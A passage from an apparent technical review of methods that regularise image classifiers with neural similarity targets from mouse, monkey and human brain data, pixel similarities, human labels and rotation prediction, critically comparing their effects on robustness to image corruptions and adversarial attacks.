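where both spreads are standard deviations. If a neuron's average response varies by 2 across images but its responses to a single image vary by 4, its weight is 0.5. An erratic neuron therefore counts for little, however strongly it responds.

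Each photograph now has a list of several thousand weighted responses. After subtracting the average list over all photographs, the researchers computed the cosine similarity for each pair:

similarity of i and j = (rᵢ · rⱼ) / (‖rᵢ‖ × ‖rⱼ‖)

where rᵢ is the centred list for photograph i. The similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. With just two neurons, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, and (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a similarity of 0.

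The pattern of similarities was stable across mice and days, but single presentations were very noisy. For the 100 repeated photographs, similarities from single presentations correlated at only 0.39 with the averages over repeats. The other 5,000 photographs were each shown only once.

The researchers therefore trained a small convolutional network to predict the neurons' responses from the photograph. The network also received the animal's pupil position, pupil size and running speed, to separate the effect of the picture from those of movement. Similarities computed from its predictions correlated at 0.73 with the averaged recordings. This denoising model plays the same role as the Monkey Predictor of Safarani and colleagues, but Li and colleagues used its output only for the 5,000 photographs that the mice had viewed once. Averaging the similarities over eight sessions gave a target for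 each of about 12.5 million pairs.

### The similarity loss

The main network was a ResNet-18 that learned to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images. At each training step it processed a batch of these images and then a batch of photograph pairs from the mouse experiment. The total loss was the usual weighted sum, and in the main experiments the similarity loss had a weight α of 20. For one pair, the similarity loss is

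[arctanh(network's similarity) − arctanh(target similarity)]²

where the network's similarity is the cosine similarity of its own centred features for the two photographs. The function arctanh(s) = ½ ln((1 + s) / (1 − s)) stretches the range from −1 to 1 over the whole number line. If the target is 0.8 and the network's value is 0.5, the loss is

(1.099 − 0.549)² ≈ 0.30

A target of 0.3 and a network value of 0 also differ by 0.3, but the loss is only about 0.10. The stretching therefore puts more weight on pairs that the mouse cortex represents as very similar.

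Nobody knows in advance which ResNet layer best corresponds to V1, so Li and colleagues computed similarities at five layers and averaged them with trainable weights that add up to 1. In most runs a single layer ended up with all the weight, typically the fifth convolutional layer, though they checked only two or three runs per setting.

They argued that matching similarities constrains the network more tightly than training it to predict each neuron's response, as Safarani and colleagues later did with monkeys. For example, suppose a layer has two features and the neurons respond only to the first. Two photographs produce the centred values (1, 3) and (1, −3) in the layer. A linear readout can predict the neurons perfectly by giving the second feature a weight of zero, but that feature stays in the layer and can still affect the classification. The layer's similarity for the two photographs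 is (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8, while the neurons' similarity is 1, so the similarity loss stays high until the second feature shrinks.

### Four comparisons

The team compared the mouse-trained network with four others. One had no similarity loss. The other three had the same loss with different targets: a shuffled version of the mouse matrix, similarities from a layer of VGG-19, and similarities from the raw recordings without the denoising model. The noise results are averages over five runs. For attacks, the table gives the median size of the smallest change that fooled the network, so larger numbers mean more robustness.

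| Target similarities | Accuracy, strongest Gaussian noise | Smallest attack, largest change to any pixel | Smallest attack, overall distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 20% | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| VGG-19 features | in between | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled mouse matrix | in between | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Raw mouse recordings | in between | not tested | not tested |
| Denoised mouse responses | about 50% | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

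The gain under noise is large, and clean accuracy fell only a little. A later review, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), lists gains of 22.5 points for noise with a standard deviation of 0.08, and 12.9 points for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. A standard deviation of 0.08 is the mildest Gaussian noise level in ImageNet-C, although it does more damage to a 32 × 32 image, which has fewer pixels to average over. The gain against attacks is small in absolute terms. An adversarially trained network withstood changes of 0.029 per pixel, more than eight times the mouse-trained network's 0.0034.

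Training on the shuffled matrix also produced about half of the improvement against attacks, by either measure, even though its targets had nothing to do with the photographs. In the monkey experiment, shuffled targets left robustness slightly below the baseline. One possible reason is that a network cannot easily learn shuffled similarities, so it does best overall by giving every pair the average target, which is close to zero because the responses are centred. Training on the shuffled matrix would then spread the photographs out in different directions, which may itself make features less fragile.

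For the VGG comparison, Li and colleagues used conv-3-1, the layer that earlier work had found to be most like V1. A target that resembled V1 by that standard still did not give as much robustness as the mouse data. However, the VGG network had been trained only to classify ImageNet, so its own features may have been sensitive to noise.

Raw recordings also failed to give the full benefit. Li and colleagues attribute this to the variability of neural responses, and a simulation in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* supports their explanation. The simulation trained student networks to match the image similarities of an adversarially trained teacher on clean CIFAR-10 images. This made the students more robust to attacks, but the benefit shrank and then disappeared as the researchers added noise to the teacher's activations. In a similar simulation on small one-dimensional signals, accuracy under attack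 was 45% with labels alone, 62% with similarity matching and 68% with adversarial training. Matching similarities can therefore transfer robustness when the source is robust and the measurements are clean, though both simulations tested attacks rather than corruptions.

The 2019 experiments tested only one corruption, Gaussian noise. In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) tested the mouse-trained network on a greyscale CIFAR-10-C. It beat the baseline on average and gained most on the noise corruptions.

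In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Learning from brains how to regularize machines* (2019), a reviewer praised the shuffled control but asked what the mouse similarity matrix encodes that the baseline network lacked. Li and colleagues could not say, and called this the most important open question about their result.

### Pixels in place of neurons

In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) retrained the denoising model on six of the mouse recording sessions. They compared its similarities with the cosine similarities between the photographs' mean-subtracted pixel values. The correlation was 0.83, so pixel similarity accounts for about 69% of the variance in the mouse-based similarities.

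The target that worked best in 2019 may thus have been closer to the pixels than to the neurons, since its correlation with the averaged recordings was 0.73. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because noise remaining in the recordings lowers the 0.73. But the denoising model is a small network that computes everything from the image, so it could easily make the targets more pixel-like than the real responses.

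Using pixel similarities as targets made the network somewhat more robust to Gaussian noise and to the Boundary Attack, which starts from a heavily altered image and reduces the alteration while keeping the network's answer wrong. It did not make the network more robust to transferred attacks, which Attias and colleagues designed against an ordinary network and then used on the one trained with pixel similarities. The mouse-based similarities cover a wider range than the pixel similarities, which may partly explain the limited success of the pixel targets.

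The researchers then replaced the pixel similarities with just three values:

- If the pixel similarity is above a threshold, the target is 1.
- If it is below minus the threshold, the target is −1.
- If it is anywhere in between, the target is 0.

They kept the loss of Li and colleagues and usually set the threshold to 0.8 and α to 10. They used values just short of 1 and −1 because arctanh is infinite at 1 and −1. With a threshold of 0.8, a pair of photographs with a pixel similarity of 0.85 gets a target of almost 1, as if they were the same image, while a pair at 0.5 gets a target of 0, as if they had nothing in common.

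Two different photographs with a similarity above 0.8 must share most of their broad pattern of light and dark, because broad patterns account for most of the contrast in natural photographs. They differ mainly in detail, so the network has to respond weakly to that detail to give both nearly the same features. Attias and colleagues found that most of this effect occurred in the first convolutional layer, which treated very similar images as small perturbations of one another.

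A noisy copy of a photograph falls within the same range. If the pixel values have a standard deviation of s and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the pixel similarity between the original and the copy is about

s / √(s² + σ²)

For s = 0.25 and σ = 0.1, the formula gives 0.93, and its value stays above 0.8 until σ reaches about 0.19. Under the rule, a moderately noisy copy would therefore count as the same image. The network never trains on such copies, so the formula does not guarantee robustness to noise, but it shows how a rule about clean photographs could carry over to noisy ones.

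The targets of 0 may also matter. Pairs of unrelated photographs rarely reach a similarity of 0.8, so most targets are presumably 0, which is also roughly what a network would learn from a shuffled mouse matrix. If so, the threshold rule encourages the same general spreading-out of representations as shuffled targets do, and also gives near-identical pairs a specific target.

Averaged over seven runs, the network with thresholded targets matched the mouse-trained one under Gaussian noise, the Boundary Attack and transferred attacks. The method also worked with colour images and with regularisation photographs from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. As few as 100 photographs, which make 4,950 pairs, gave a useful gain.

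Using CIFAR-10 for both losses meets the strictest definition of a clean-image method, because the network then learns only from its usual training images. However, Attias and colleagues suggest screening settings with a quick Gaussian noise test, so noisy images can influence the choice of threshold and α.

Their criterion for acceptable settings also lets clean accuracy fall to 90% of the baseline's, for example from 90% to 81%. The actual loss seems smaller. A short conference version, *Pixel-Based Similarities as Alternative to Neural Data in CNN Regularization* (Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid, 2024), describes it as slight on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and absent on MNIST.

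### Results on the corruption benchmark

Attias and colleagues tested their greyscale network on all 15 corruptions of a greyscale CIFAR-10-C, and its average accuracy was higher than the baseline's. They plot each corruption separately at severity 4, where they report that the method helped "in all cases". Yet they cite the same plot when they list reduced effectiveness on specific corruptions as a limitation.

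The two statements are compatible if accuracy improved on every corruption but only very slightly on some. The paper plots the fifteen accuracies but does not give the numbers, so small gains are hard to distinguish from none. The method helped most with Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. The grouped results suggest that it helped less with the group at the other end of the frequency scale, which contains snow, frost, fog, brightness and contrast.

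The researchers also compared a colour version with established methods at severity 5. It beat a standard network but was less accurate than a PRIME-trained ResNet-18 and two adversarially trained networks. According to an earlier version of the paper, they chose their most robust model on CIFAR-10-C for this comparison, which favoured their method. Data augmentation and adversarial training therefore remain better for anyone who only wants the most robust classifier. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* criticises most studies of brain data for comparing their networks only with ordinary ones, a weakness this comparison at least avoids.

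Neither the thresholded pixel similarities nor the mouse-based similarities gave useful protection against an attack called SimBA. SimBA changes a single pixel or frequency pattern at a time and keeps each change that lowers the network's confidence in the right answer. The shared failure strengthens the case that both targets work in the same way. Similar gains in accuracy under noise would be weaker evidence on their own, because many unrelated methods produce such gains.

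### Random targets with the statistics of V1

Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues (2019), in *Improved object recognition using neural networks*, had already used data from monkeys to question whether the content of neural data matters. Jain and colleagues cite these experiments for the finding that random targets can work about as well as V1 data. Federer and colleagues measured accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images and tolerance of wrong labels in the training set, but did not test corrupted images.

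The recordings came from 392 V1 neurons in three anaesthetised monkeys, which viewed 270 natural images. The team computed cosine similarities between the neurons' responses and trained the V1 layer of CORnet-Z to reproduce them, without the arctanh. They applied this similarity loss only during the first 10 of 100 passes through the training data and held it at a fixed fraction of the classification loss, with 0.1 working best.

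Accuracy rose from 46.5% to 49.7%. With Adam, a different training algorithm, it rose only from 49.2% to 50.1%, so much of the benefit may have come from making training work better. The V1 targets also improved test accuracy when the team shuffled 10% to 50% of the training labels.

They then tried three kinds of random target. For the first, they shuffled the images separately for each neuron, which preserved each neuron's range of responses but destroyed all information about the pictures. These targets did nearly as well as the real ones. For the second, they drew random numbers with the same mean (0.495) and variance (0.582²) as the V1 responses. These helped, but less. For the third, they raised the mean to 5, and most of the benefit disappeared.

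The types of error followed the same pattern. CIFAR-100 groups its categories into 20 broader classes, such as small mammals. Confusing a mouse with a squirrel, another small mammal, is a milder mistake than confusing it with a skyscraper.

| Target similarities | Errors within the right broader class |
|---|---|
| None | 22.8% |
| V1 recordings | 23.9% |
| Shuffled V1 recordings | 23.9% |
| Random, V1-like mean and variance | 23.7% |
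| Random, mean of 5 | 22.6% |

A short calculation suggests why the mean mattered. Federer and colleagues did not centre the responses before computing similarities. For two independent lists of random numbers with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the cosine similarity is then about

μ² / (μ² + σ²)

This is 0.42 for the V1-like numbers and 0.99 for the numbers with a mean of 5. The V1-like targets required the network to represent different images fairly distinctly, while the others required it to represent all images almost identically. The useful "statistics of V1" may be little more than a sensible average distance between images. This fits both the researchers' observation that first-layer activations varied more after training on V1 similarities and the partial success of the shuffled mouse matrix.

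The position of the target mattered as well. When Federer and colleagues applied V1 similarities to deeper layers, accuracy fell below the baseline.

### Whether the mouse data were necessary

The similarity loss probably doesn't need mouse data on small images. Pixel similarities with a threshold reproduced the mouse data's main gains and its failure against SimBA, while the raw recordings, the most direct biological target, did not give the full benefit. A sensible average distance between images may explain much of what Federer and colleagues found, but it can't fully explain robustness to noise, because the real mouse matrix clearly outperformed the shuffled one in Li and colleagues' noise tests.

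The mouse data contributed something beyond plain pixel similarity, which worked less well until Attias and colleagues added a threshold. They also had the mouse result as a guide to what a good target should achieve. It is still unknown whether plain pixel similarity lacked something biological or just a wider range of values. A simple test would be to stretch the pixel similarities to the range of the mouse-based ones, without a threshold. Another would be to shuffle only the part of the mouse matrix that pixels do not predict, and check whether any robustness disappears.

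These results don't establish what caused the gain in Safarani and colleagues' monkey experiment, where the network predicted individual responses instead of similarities. Pixels are also a less promising substitute for later visual areas, where two photographs of the same object can produce similar responses even when their pixels are almost entirely different.

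## Targets from higher brain areas and from human judgements

V1 responses change when an object moves even slightly. In contrast, an IT neuron that responds to an object usually keeps responding when the object changes in size, position or rotation, as Djambazovska notes in *Bridging Artificial and Primate Vision* (2023). A network that learned to imitate IT might therefore tolerate a wider range of image changes than one that learned to imitate V1.

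The best-known experiments with higher brain areas support this for adversarial attacks. Only two of them tested corruptions. Both used small, dated networks, and they found gains on different corruptions.

### Aligning a network with macaque IT

In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) recorded from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of six macaques. They then fine-tuned networks to make a late layer more similar to IT while preserving object recognition accuracy. According to Jain and colleagues, the network was CORnet-S, a deeper relative of CORnet-Z that had been pretrained on ImageNet, and the similarity measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA).

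CKA compares two sets of responses to the same images, here the network's and the brain's. In its simplest form, it starts by centring each set and taking the dot product of the responses to every pair of images. This gives a matrix K for the network and a matrix L for the brain. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two matrices:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Like the loss that Li and colleagues used with mice, CKA depends only on how images relate to one another, so it doesn't require matching individual units to neurons. But it gives one score for a whole batch of images instead of one for each pair.

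Suppose a batch has two cats and two cars, and IT responds with +1 to the cats and −1 to the cars. The network has one feature that does the same. It also has a texture feature, which responds with +a to one cat and one car and −a to the others. CKA then works out as

1 / √(1 + a⁴)

CKA is 0.24 at a = 2, 0.71 at a = 1 and 0.97 at a = 0.5. Raising CKA therefore shrinks the texture feature, which could make the network less sensitive to changes in texture. But CKA is already close to 1 when the texture feature is half as strong as the category feature, so removing the texture feature completely would raise CKA only slightly.

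Dapello and colleagues produced networks that resembled IT to different degrees, and checked the resemblance on animals whose recordings they had not used in training. Networks that resembled IT more closely also matched human behaviour more closely and were more adversarially robust. This is better evidence than a correlation across unrelated published networks, because the researchers created the differences in IT-likeness themselves. However, the training settings that made a network more IT-like may also have changed its other properties.

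The gains extended to images with different statistics, but not to object categories missing from the IT training set. A network that had only become less sensitive to fine detail would probably have improved on every category. The network therefore seems to have learned something about particular kinds of object from the IT data, which is a serious limitation for a classifier with 1,000 categories.

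IT may also be a less robust source of training targets than is often assumed. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) describes a way to measure how strongly small, optimised image changes affect individual sites in macaque IT. As the title indicates, adversarially trained networks may already be as robust as these sites. The comparison concerns attacks on single sites, so IT targets could still help with robustness to noise, blur or fog.

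### Seven regions of the human brain

If later visual areas provide better training targets, robustness should increase with each successive area used. Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, tested this with human functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates activity in small blocks of brain tissue from changes in blood oxygen. (This is a different team from the Shao and colleagues who matched the gradients of teacher and student.)

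The main results rely on one participant, who viewed 9,841 different photographs, most of them three times. The researchers used seven brain regions: V1, V2, V4 and four later ones called LO, VO, PHC and TO. For each region, they trained a ResNet-18 to predict the brain's responses from the photograph, much as Safarani and colleagues had done with their Monkey Predictor. They then used these predictors to generate targets for ImageNet photographs that the participant had never viewed.

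The main network was another ResNet-18, which learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 50 categories. An extra output, the neural head, learned to match the predicted brain responses. The researchers attached it to the last shared layer, just before the classifier. They trained one such network for each region and four more for comparison:

- One network had no neural head.
- One learned the outputs of an untrained predictor with random weights.
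- Two learned V1 or TO responses to the wrong photographs.

The untrained predictor is an especially useful control because its outputs, unlike shuffled responses, depend on the photograph, so each image gets a consistent but arbitrary target. It is an imperfect match for the real targets, however, because an untrained network's outputs may differ little between photographs.

All four comparison networks were about equally vulnerable to attacks. The networks trained on V1 and V2 did better, followed by V4, then LO, VO and PHC, and finally TO. The order was the same for several other attacks, including AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that is harder to defeat by hiding a network's gradients. The order also held on CIFAR-100, where the gains were smaller, and when the researchers reused the networks' features to write captions. Scans from three other participants gave a similar order.

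Shao and colleagues divided each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on clean images, which can favour a network with low clean accuracy. For example, a fall from 80% to 40% scores 0.50, but a fall from 70% to 38% scores higher, at 0.54. This bias does not seem to explain the result. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) show the undivided accuracies for five training runs per network, and robustness still rises from the early regions to the later ones. They also found that a preference for particular spatial frequencies does not fully explain the gains.

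It is less certain that the order reflects how the brain builds up object recognition. TO had the best fMRI signal and the most accurate predictor, which Shao and colleagues acknowledge may be why it came first. TO is also sensitive to motion, and researchers rarely study it for object recognition, so it is hard to explain by function alone why it came ahead of LO, a region known for processing shape.

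The position of the neural head may also have put V1 at a disadvantage. The head was attached to the last shared layer, which averages over positions in the image, but V1 activity depends on where things are. Safarani and colleagues attached their V1 targets to an early layer, and Federer and colleagues found that V1 targets lowered accuracy when applied to deeper layers. A fairer comparison would attach each region's targets to the layer that predicts that region best.

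The networks trained on later regions also relied more on shape. When shown pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a llama with the texture of broccoli, they labelled more of them by shape. Networks trained with stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, had a loss that changed just as gradually around each image, but they relied less on shape and were more vulnerable to attacks transferred from another network.

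Relying on shape might help with corruptions that destroy texture, but the researchers tested robustness only against adversarial attacks.

### IT targets and common corruptions

Jain and colleagues set out to extend the earlier IT work to corruptions. They aligned CORnet-Z with V1, V4 and IT separately and with all three together. Aligning it with V1 alone gave no significant gain. The other recordings came from 88 sites in V4 and 168 sites in IT, made while macaques viewed 3,200 images.

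They first used DCCA, the correlation loss described earlier. For the three areas together, they also tried two losses from self-supervised learning, in which networks learn from images without labels. InfoNCE makes the network's representation of an image more similar to the brain's representation of the same image than to the brain's representations of other images. VICReg reduces the distance between the two representations of each image, keeps every feature varied across images, and discourages features from duplicating one another.

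The table shows which of the 19 corruptions improved significantly over the baseline, after correction for multiple tests.

| Brain areas | Loss | Significant gains | Effect of shuffling the brain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | DCCA | None | Not tested |
| V4 | DCCA | None | Not tested |
| IT | DCCA | Pixelation, JPEG | Not tested |
| All three | DCCA | None | Worse on all 19 |
| All three | InfoNCE | Contrast | No effect |
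| All three | VICReg | Contrast, saturation, fog, frost | Worse on 9 |

IT was the only single area that helped, as expected from the argument for later areas. But the gain was narrow, and V1 and V4 may have done worse partly because their recordings covered fewer neurons or sites.

The VICReg result is more interesting because training on Gaussian noise, adversarial training and Safarani and colleagues' V1 targets all do poorly on fog and low contrast. With VICReg, the network trained with correctly matched brain data beat both the baseline and the network trained with shuffled data on contrast, fog and frost. InfoNCE also improved accuracy under low contrast, but shuffling the brain data made no difference, so that gain can't have come from information the brain data held about the images.

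The gains were consistent but may have been small. Based on the reported statistics for ten paired runs, the average VICReg gain works out to about 2.3 times the standard deviation of the gain across runs for contrast, and about 1.2 times for saturation. A small gain that appears in nearly every run can produce these ratios. The network also classified only about 45% of clean images correctly.

Jain and colleagues used VICReg only with all three areas (V1, V4 and IT) together, so their experiments don't establish their conclusion that aligning several areas works better than aligning one. DCCA was the only loss they tried both ways, and it gave two significant gains with IT alone and none with the combination. Training with VICReg on IT alone would show whether V1 and V4 contribute anything.

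Djambazovska's master's thesis used far more brain data, with recordings covering more than 4,300 IT sites in five macaques and about 700,000 images. The main network was an AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet. It then trained on alternating batches of ImageNet photographs and images that three of the monkeys had viewed, and learned to predict each IT site's response from the network's late features. The two losses had equal weight in the standard version.

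This network became more accurate under most of the image changes tested. Its accuracy was 27.67% higher than the original AlexNet's under elastic transformations and 12.74% higher under random rotations. It became slightly less accurate under Gaussian noise and clearly less accurate under salt-and-pepper noise, which altered half of all pixels. The V1 experiments showed nearly the opposite pattern, with noise among the corruptions under which accuracy improved. IT neurons tolerate changes in position and rotation, which could explain the difference.

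Several features of the experiment make this explanation uncertain:

- The network also improved on undistorted photographs, so it may simply have become a better classifier.
- Djambazovska trained a control network on extra ImageNet photographs without brain data, but compared the results on distorted images with the original AlexNet instead. Some of the improvement may come from the extra training.
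- No network learned from shuffled IT responses.
- The thesis gives two different sources for the ImageNet photographs used in fine-tuning, the training set and the validation set. The test photographs came from the validation set, so if the second account is right, some of them may have appeared in training.

A second network, trained only to predict IT responses, gave the opposite result on noise. Djambazovska trained a simple classifier on the network's features to label clean CIFAR-10 images, and the classifier beat the baseline under Gaussian and shot noise at every severity. The easier dataset or the different classifier could explain the conflicting results, as Djambazovska suggests, so it is unclear whether IT targets help or hurt with noise.

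The two studies' results also conflict. Jain and colleagues included elastic transformations in their tests, but IT alignment gave no significant gain on them. The studies used different networks, losses and amounts of brain data, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

### Labels and similarity judgements from people

People can also supply targets without a brain scanner. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, asked about 50 people to label each of the 10,000 images in CIFAR-10's test set, and trained networks on the full distribution of answers. If 45 people call an image a cat and five call it a dog, the target is 90% cat and 10% dog. The usual loss for such a target is

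loss = −0.9 × ln(network's probability for cat) − 0.1 × ln(network's probability for dog)

With the human target, an answer of 99% cat and 1% dog has a loss of 0.47, while an answer of 90% cat and 10% dog has a loss of 0.33. With the ordinary label, which counts the image as entirely a cat, the more confident answer would have the lower loss. Training on the human target therefore penalizes the network for being certain about an image that people find ambiguous.

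Training on human judgements amounts to distillation with a crowd of people as the teacher. The networks generalised better to other collections of photographs with the same ten categories and became more robust to adversarial attacks. They were not tested on noise, blur or fog. People cope well with many such distortions, but training a network to match their judgements on clean images may pass on little of that ability, as with distillation from another network.

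A test on corruptions would also need a control, because softer labels of any kind make a network less confident. Researchers could swap the label distributions between images of the same category. This would keep the overall uncertainty the same but remove the information about which cats look like dogs.

In a common task for collecting similarity judgements, people look at three pictures and choose the odd one out. If most people pick the car from a cat, a dog and a car, the cat and dog should be closer to each other in the network's representation than either is to the car.

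*Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) used such choices to learn a linear transformation of the representations of trained networks. A simple version disturbed the relationships between very similar images and made the representations less useful. A version that preserved those relationships improved learning from a few examples and the detection of anomalous images. These tests measure how well a representation is organised and did not include added noise or blur.

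In principle, a linear transformation could still help with corruptions. If noise moved an image's features mainly in directions that don't affect people's judgements, the transformation could shrink the features along those directions. It could not recover information lost in earlier layers.

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) trained a teacher model to imitate human similarity judgements, then fine-tuned other networks to match its representations. The fine-tuned networks did better on several kinds of changed test data, including unfamiliar subtypes of a category and ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong. These photographs may show an object in an unusual place or pose, so success on these tests does not establish robustness to noise, blur or compression.

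### Human-likeness and robustness in existing networks

In the experiments above, researchers changed a network's training target and measured the effect on its robustness. Others have tested whether, among existing networks, the more human-like ones are also more robust. This second approach covers many more networks, but it can't show that being human-like makes a network more robust, because the networks also differ in size, training data and many other respects.

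*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared 118 networks on 106 benchmarks, which measured similarity to brain recordings, similarity to human behaviour, or performance on engineering tasks such as recognising low-contrast images. The researchers then attacked each network at three small strengths, changing each pixel value by at most 1/255.

| Average score | Most variance in robustness explained | Equivalent correlation |
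|---|---|---|
| Similarity to brain recordings | 13% | 0.36 |
| Similarity to human behaviour | 7.1% | 0.27 |
| Engineering tasks | 27% | 0.52 |

The behavioural score was significantly related to robustness only at the weakest attack strength. On average, then, human-likeness predicts adversarial robustness poorly, and less well than performance on engineering tasks does.

Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better, especially those concerned with texture and shape. This fits Shao and colleagues' finding that networks trained on later regions relied more on shape. However, the best few benchmarks were picked from 106, so they would probably predict robustness less well on a new set of networks.

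Hoak and colleagues also left out seven networks with a built-in imitation of V1 because AutoAttack would not run on them. They suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated how well such networks resist attacks.

These weak correlations are compatible with Dapello and colleagues' result. Most published networks were never trained on brain data, and their brain scores may vary for reasons unrelated to robustness, so fine-tuning a given network on IT could still make it more robust. However, the correlations make it risky to expect an existing network to be robust because it has a high brain score.

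*How well do models of visual cortex generalize* is more closely related to corruptions, since it examined networks' performance on images unlike their training data. Standard measures of this performance did not reliably indicate how well a network could predict responses in primate visual cortex. Only adversarial robustness did, for responses to naturalistic images. The gains in adversarial robustness from IT and fMRI targets therefore do not guarantee similar gains on other unfamiliar images.

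Other studies examine the reverse question of whether robust networks are human-like. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* reviews mixed evidence, including findings that robust networks still make different errors from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this directly with four adversarially trained networks. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures that two of the networks labelled differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

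Each network agreed with individual people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made to distinguish it from another network, whereas the majority choice of the other participants agreed with them on 85.0% to 86.8%. The two networks always gave opposite answers, so each human choice agreed with exactly one of them, and the average over all four networks had to be about 50% however human-like they were. The result does show that none of the four was clearly more human-like than the others.

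Seventeen other robust networks give a fairer measure because they were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. These networks have much in common with human vision but are far from matching it, at least on pictures designed to be divisive. The experiment does not test the reverse claim, that making a network more human-like makes it more robust.

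## Predicting rotation and depth alongside the main task

Brain recordings and robust teachers take effort to obtain, and both may transfer information learned from distorted images. Self-supervised learning can avoid both problems because a program computes the targets, such as the angle of a rotated picture, from the training images.

### Predicting the angle

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, trained a 40-layer network to classify CIFAR-10 images and recognise rotations at the same time. For every image, a program made four versions, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The main output learned the category of the upright image. A second output learned to predict the angle of each version. The loss was

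total loss = classification loss + 0.5 × rotation loss

rotation loss = −¼ × (ln p₀ + ln p₉₀ + ln p₁₈₀ + ln p₂₇₀)

where each p is the probability that the network gives to the correct angle. A network that guesses gives each angle a probability of 1/4, so its rotation loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. At 90% for every correct angle, the loss is about 0.11.

Both outputs are computed from the last hidden layer, so the rotation target can affect the whole network except the classification output. The V1 targets of Safarani and colleagues directly affected only five layers.

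Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 72.3% to 76.9%. The average covers 19 corruptions, the main 15 and four extra, and the researchers did not tune on any of them. Accuracy rose by 11.6 points under Gaussian noise, 11.4 under glass blur, 8.9 under both shot noise and contrast changes, and 4.2 under frost. It fell only under JPEG compression, and the loss was small. The gain under contrast changes is unusual because several of the earlier methods do poorly there.

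Clean accuracy also rose, from 94.7% to 95.5%. This cut the clean error by 15%, from 5.3% to 4.5%, though Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as no real change. The error under corruption fell by 17%, from 27.7% to 23.1%, so the network improved almost as much, proportionally, on clean images as on corrupted ones. However, the accuracy lost to corruption shrank from 22.4 to 18.6 percentage points, which suggests some extra robustness.

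### Smaller gains in later experiments

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, repeated the joint training as a baseline for their own method. They used smaller ResNets, weighted the two losses equally and split the network into a branch for each task before the last group of layers. In most experiments they replaced batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from many images, with group normalisation, which uses only the image being processed.

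The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the rotation task added. The first column averages over five severities. The other columns cover only severity 5 and are calculated from Sun and colleagues' published results.

| Images | Hendrycks and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Sun and colleagues, CIFAR-10, group norm. | Sun and colleagues, CIFAR-10, batch norm. | Sun and colleagues, ImageNet, group norm. |
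|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Gaussian noise | +11.6 | +1.1 | −6.8 | +0.8 |
| Shot noise | +8.9 | +1.9 | −6.8 | +1.1 |
| Glass blur | +11.4 | +3.2 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Frost | +4.2 | +1.9 | −0.5 | +0.9 |
| Contrast | +8.9 | −0.3 | +10.6 | +1.3 |
| JPEG | small loss | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Average over all corruptions | +4.6 | +1.3 | −0.1 | +1.0 |

With group normalisation, the rotation task helped on 11 of the 15 CIFAR-10 corruptions, but the average gain was not much larger than the gain on clean images. The average gain was between 0.6 and 0.9 points at severities 1 to 3. With batch normalisation, which Hendrycks and colleagues also used, there was no average gain at severity 5. Accuracy on the contrast corruption improved as much as in the original study, but accuracy under noise fell instead of rising. The two studies used different networks, rotation loss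 weights and severities, so it is unclear which difference caused the conflicting results.

Normalisation mattered far more than the auxiliary target. Without any rotation task, switching from batch to group normalisation lowered the average error at severity 5 from 46.5% to 34.6%.

The reported figures for the original result also conflict. Sun and colleagues report an average error of 28.6% for the rotation-trained network of Hendrycks and colleagues, who supplied the figures, but the published accuracy of 76.9% implies an error of 23.1%. Averaging over 15 corruptions instead of 19 can't explain the difference, because the four extra corruptions would need an average error of about 2.5%, which is lower than the network's error on clean images. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the 4.6-point gain is uncertain.

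The size of the ImageNet gain also depends heavily on the measure. Average accuracy at severity 5 rose from 13.4% to 14.4%, but the same result scores about 119% on the accuracy ratio that Safarani and colleagues used, again without glass blur. About two thirds of the 19 points above 100% come from the three noise corruptions, where accuracy was at most 2.0% without the rotation task and at most 3.1% with it. The V1 network's score of 118% isn't directly comparable, because it was measured on different images and over all severities, but a score of this size can clearly come from a very small gain in accuracy.

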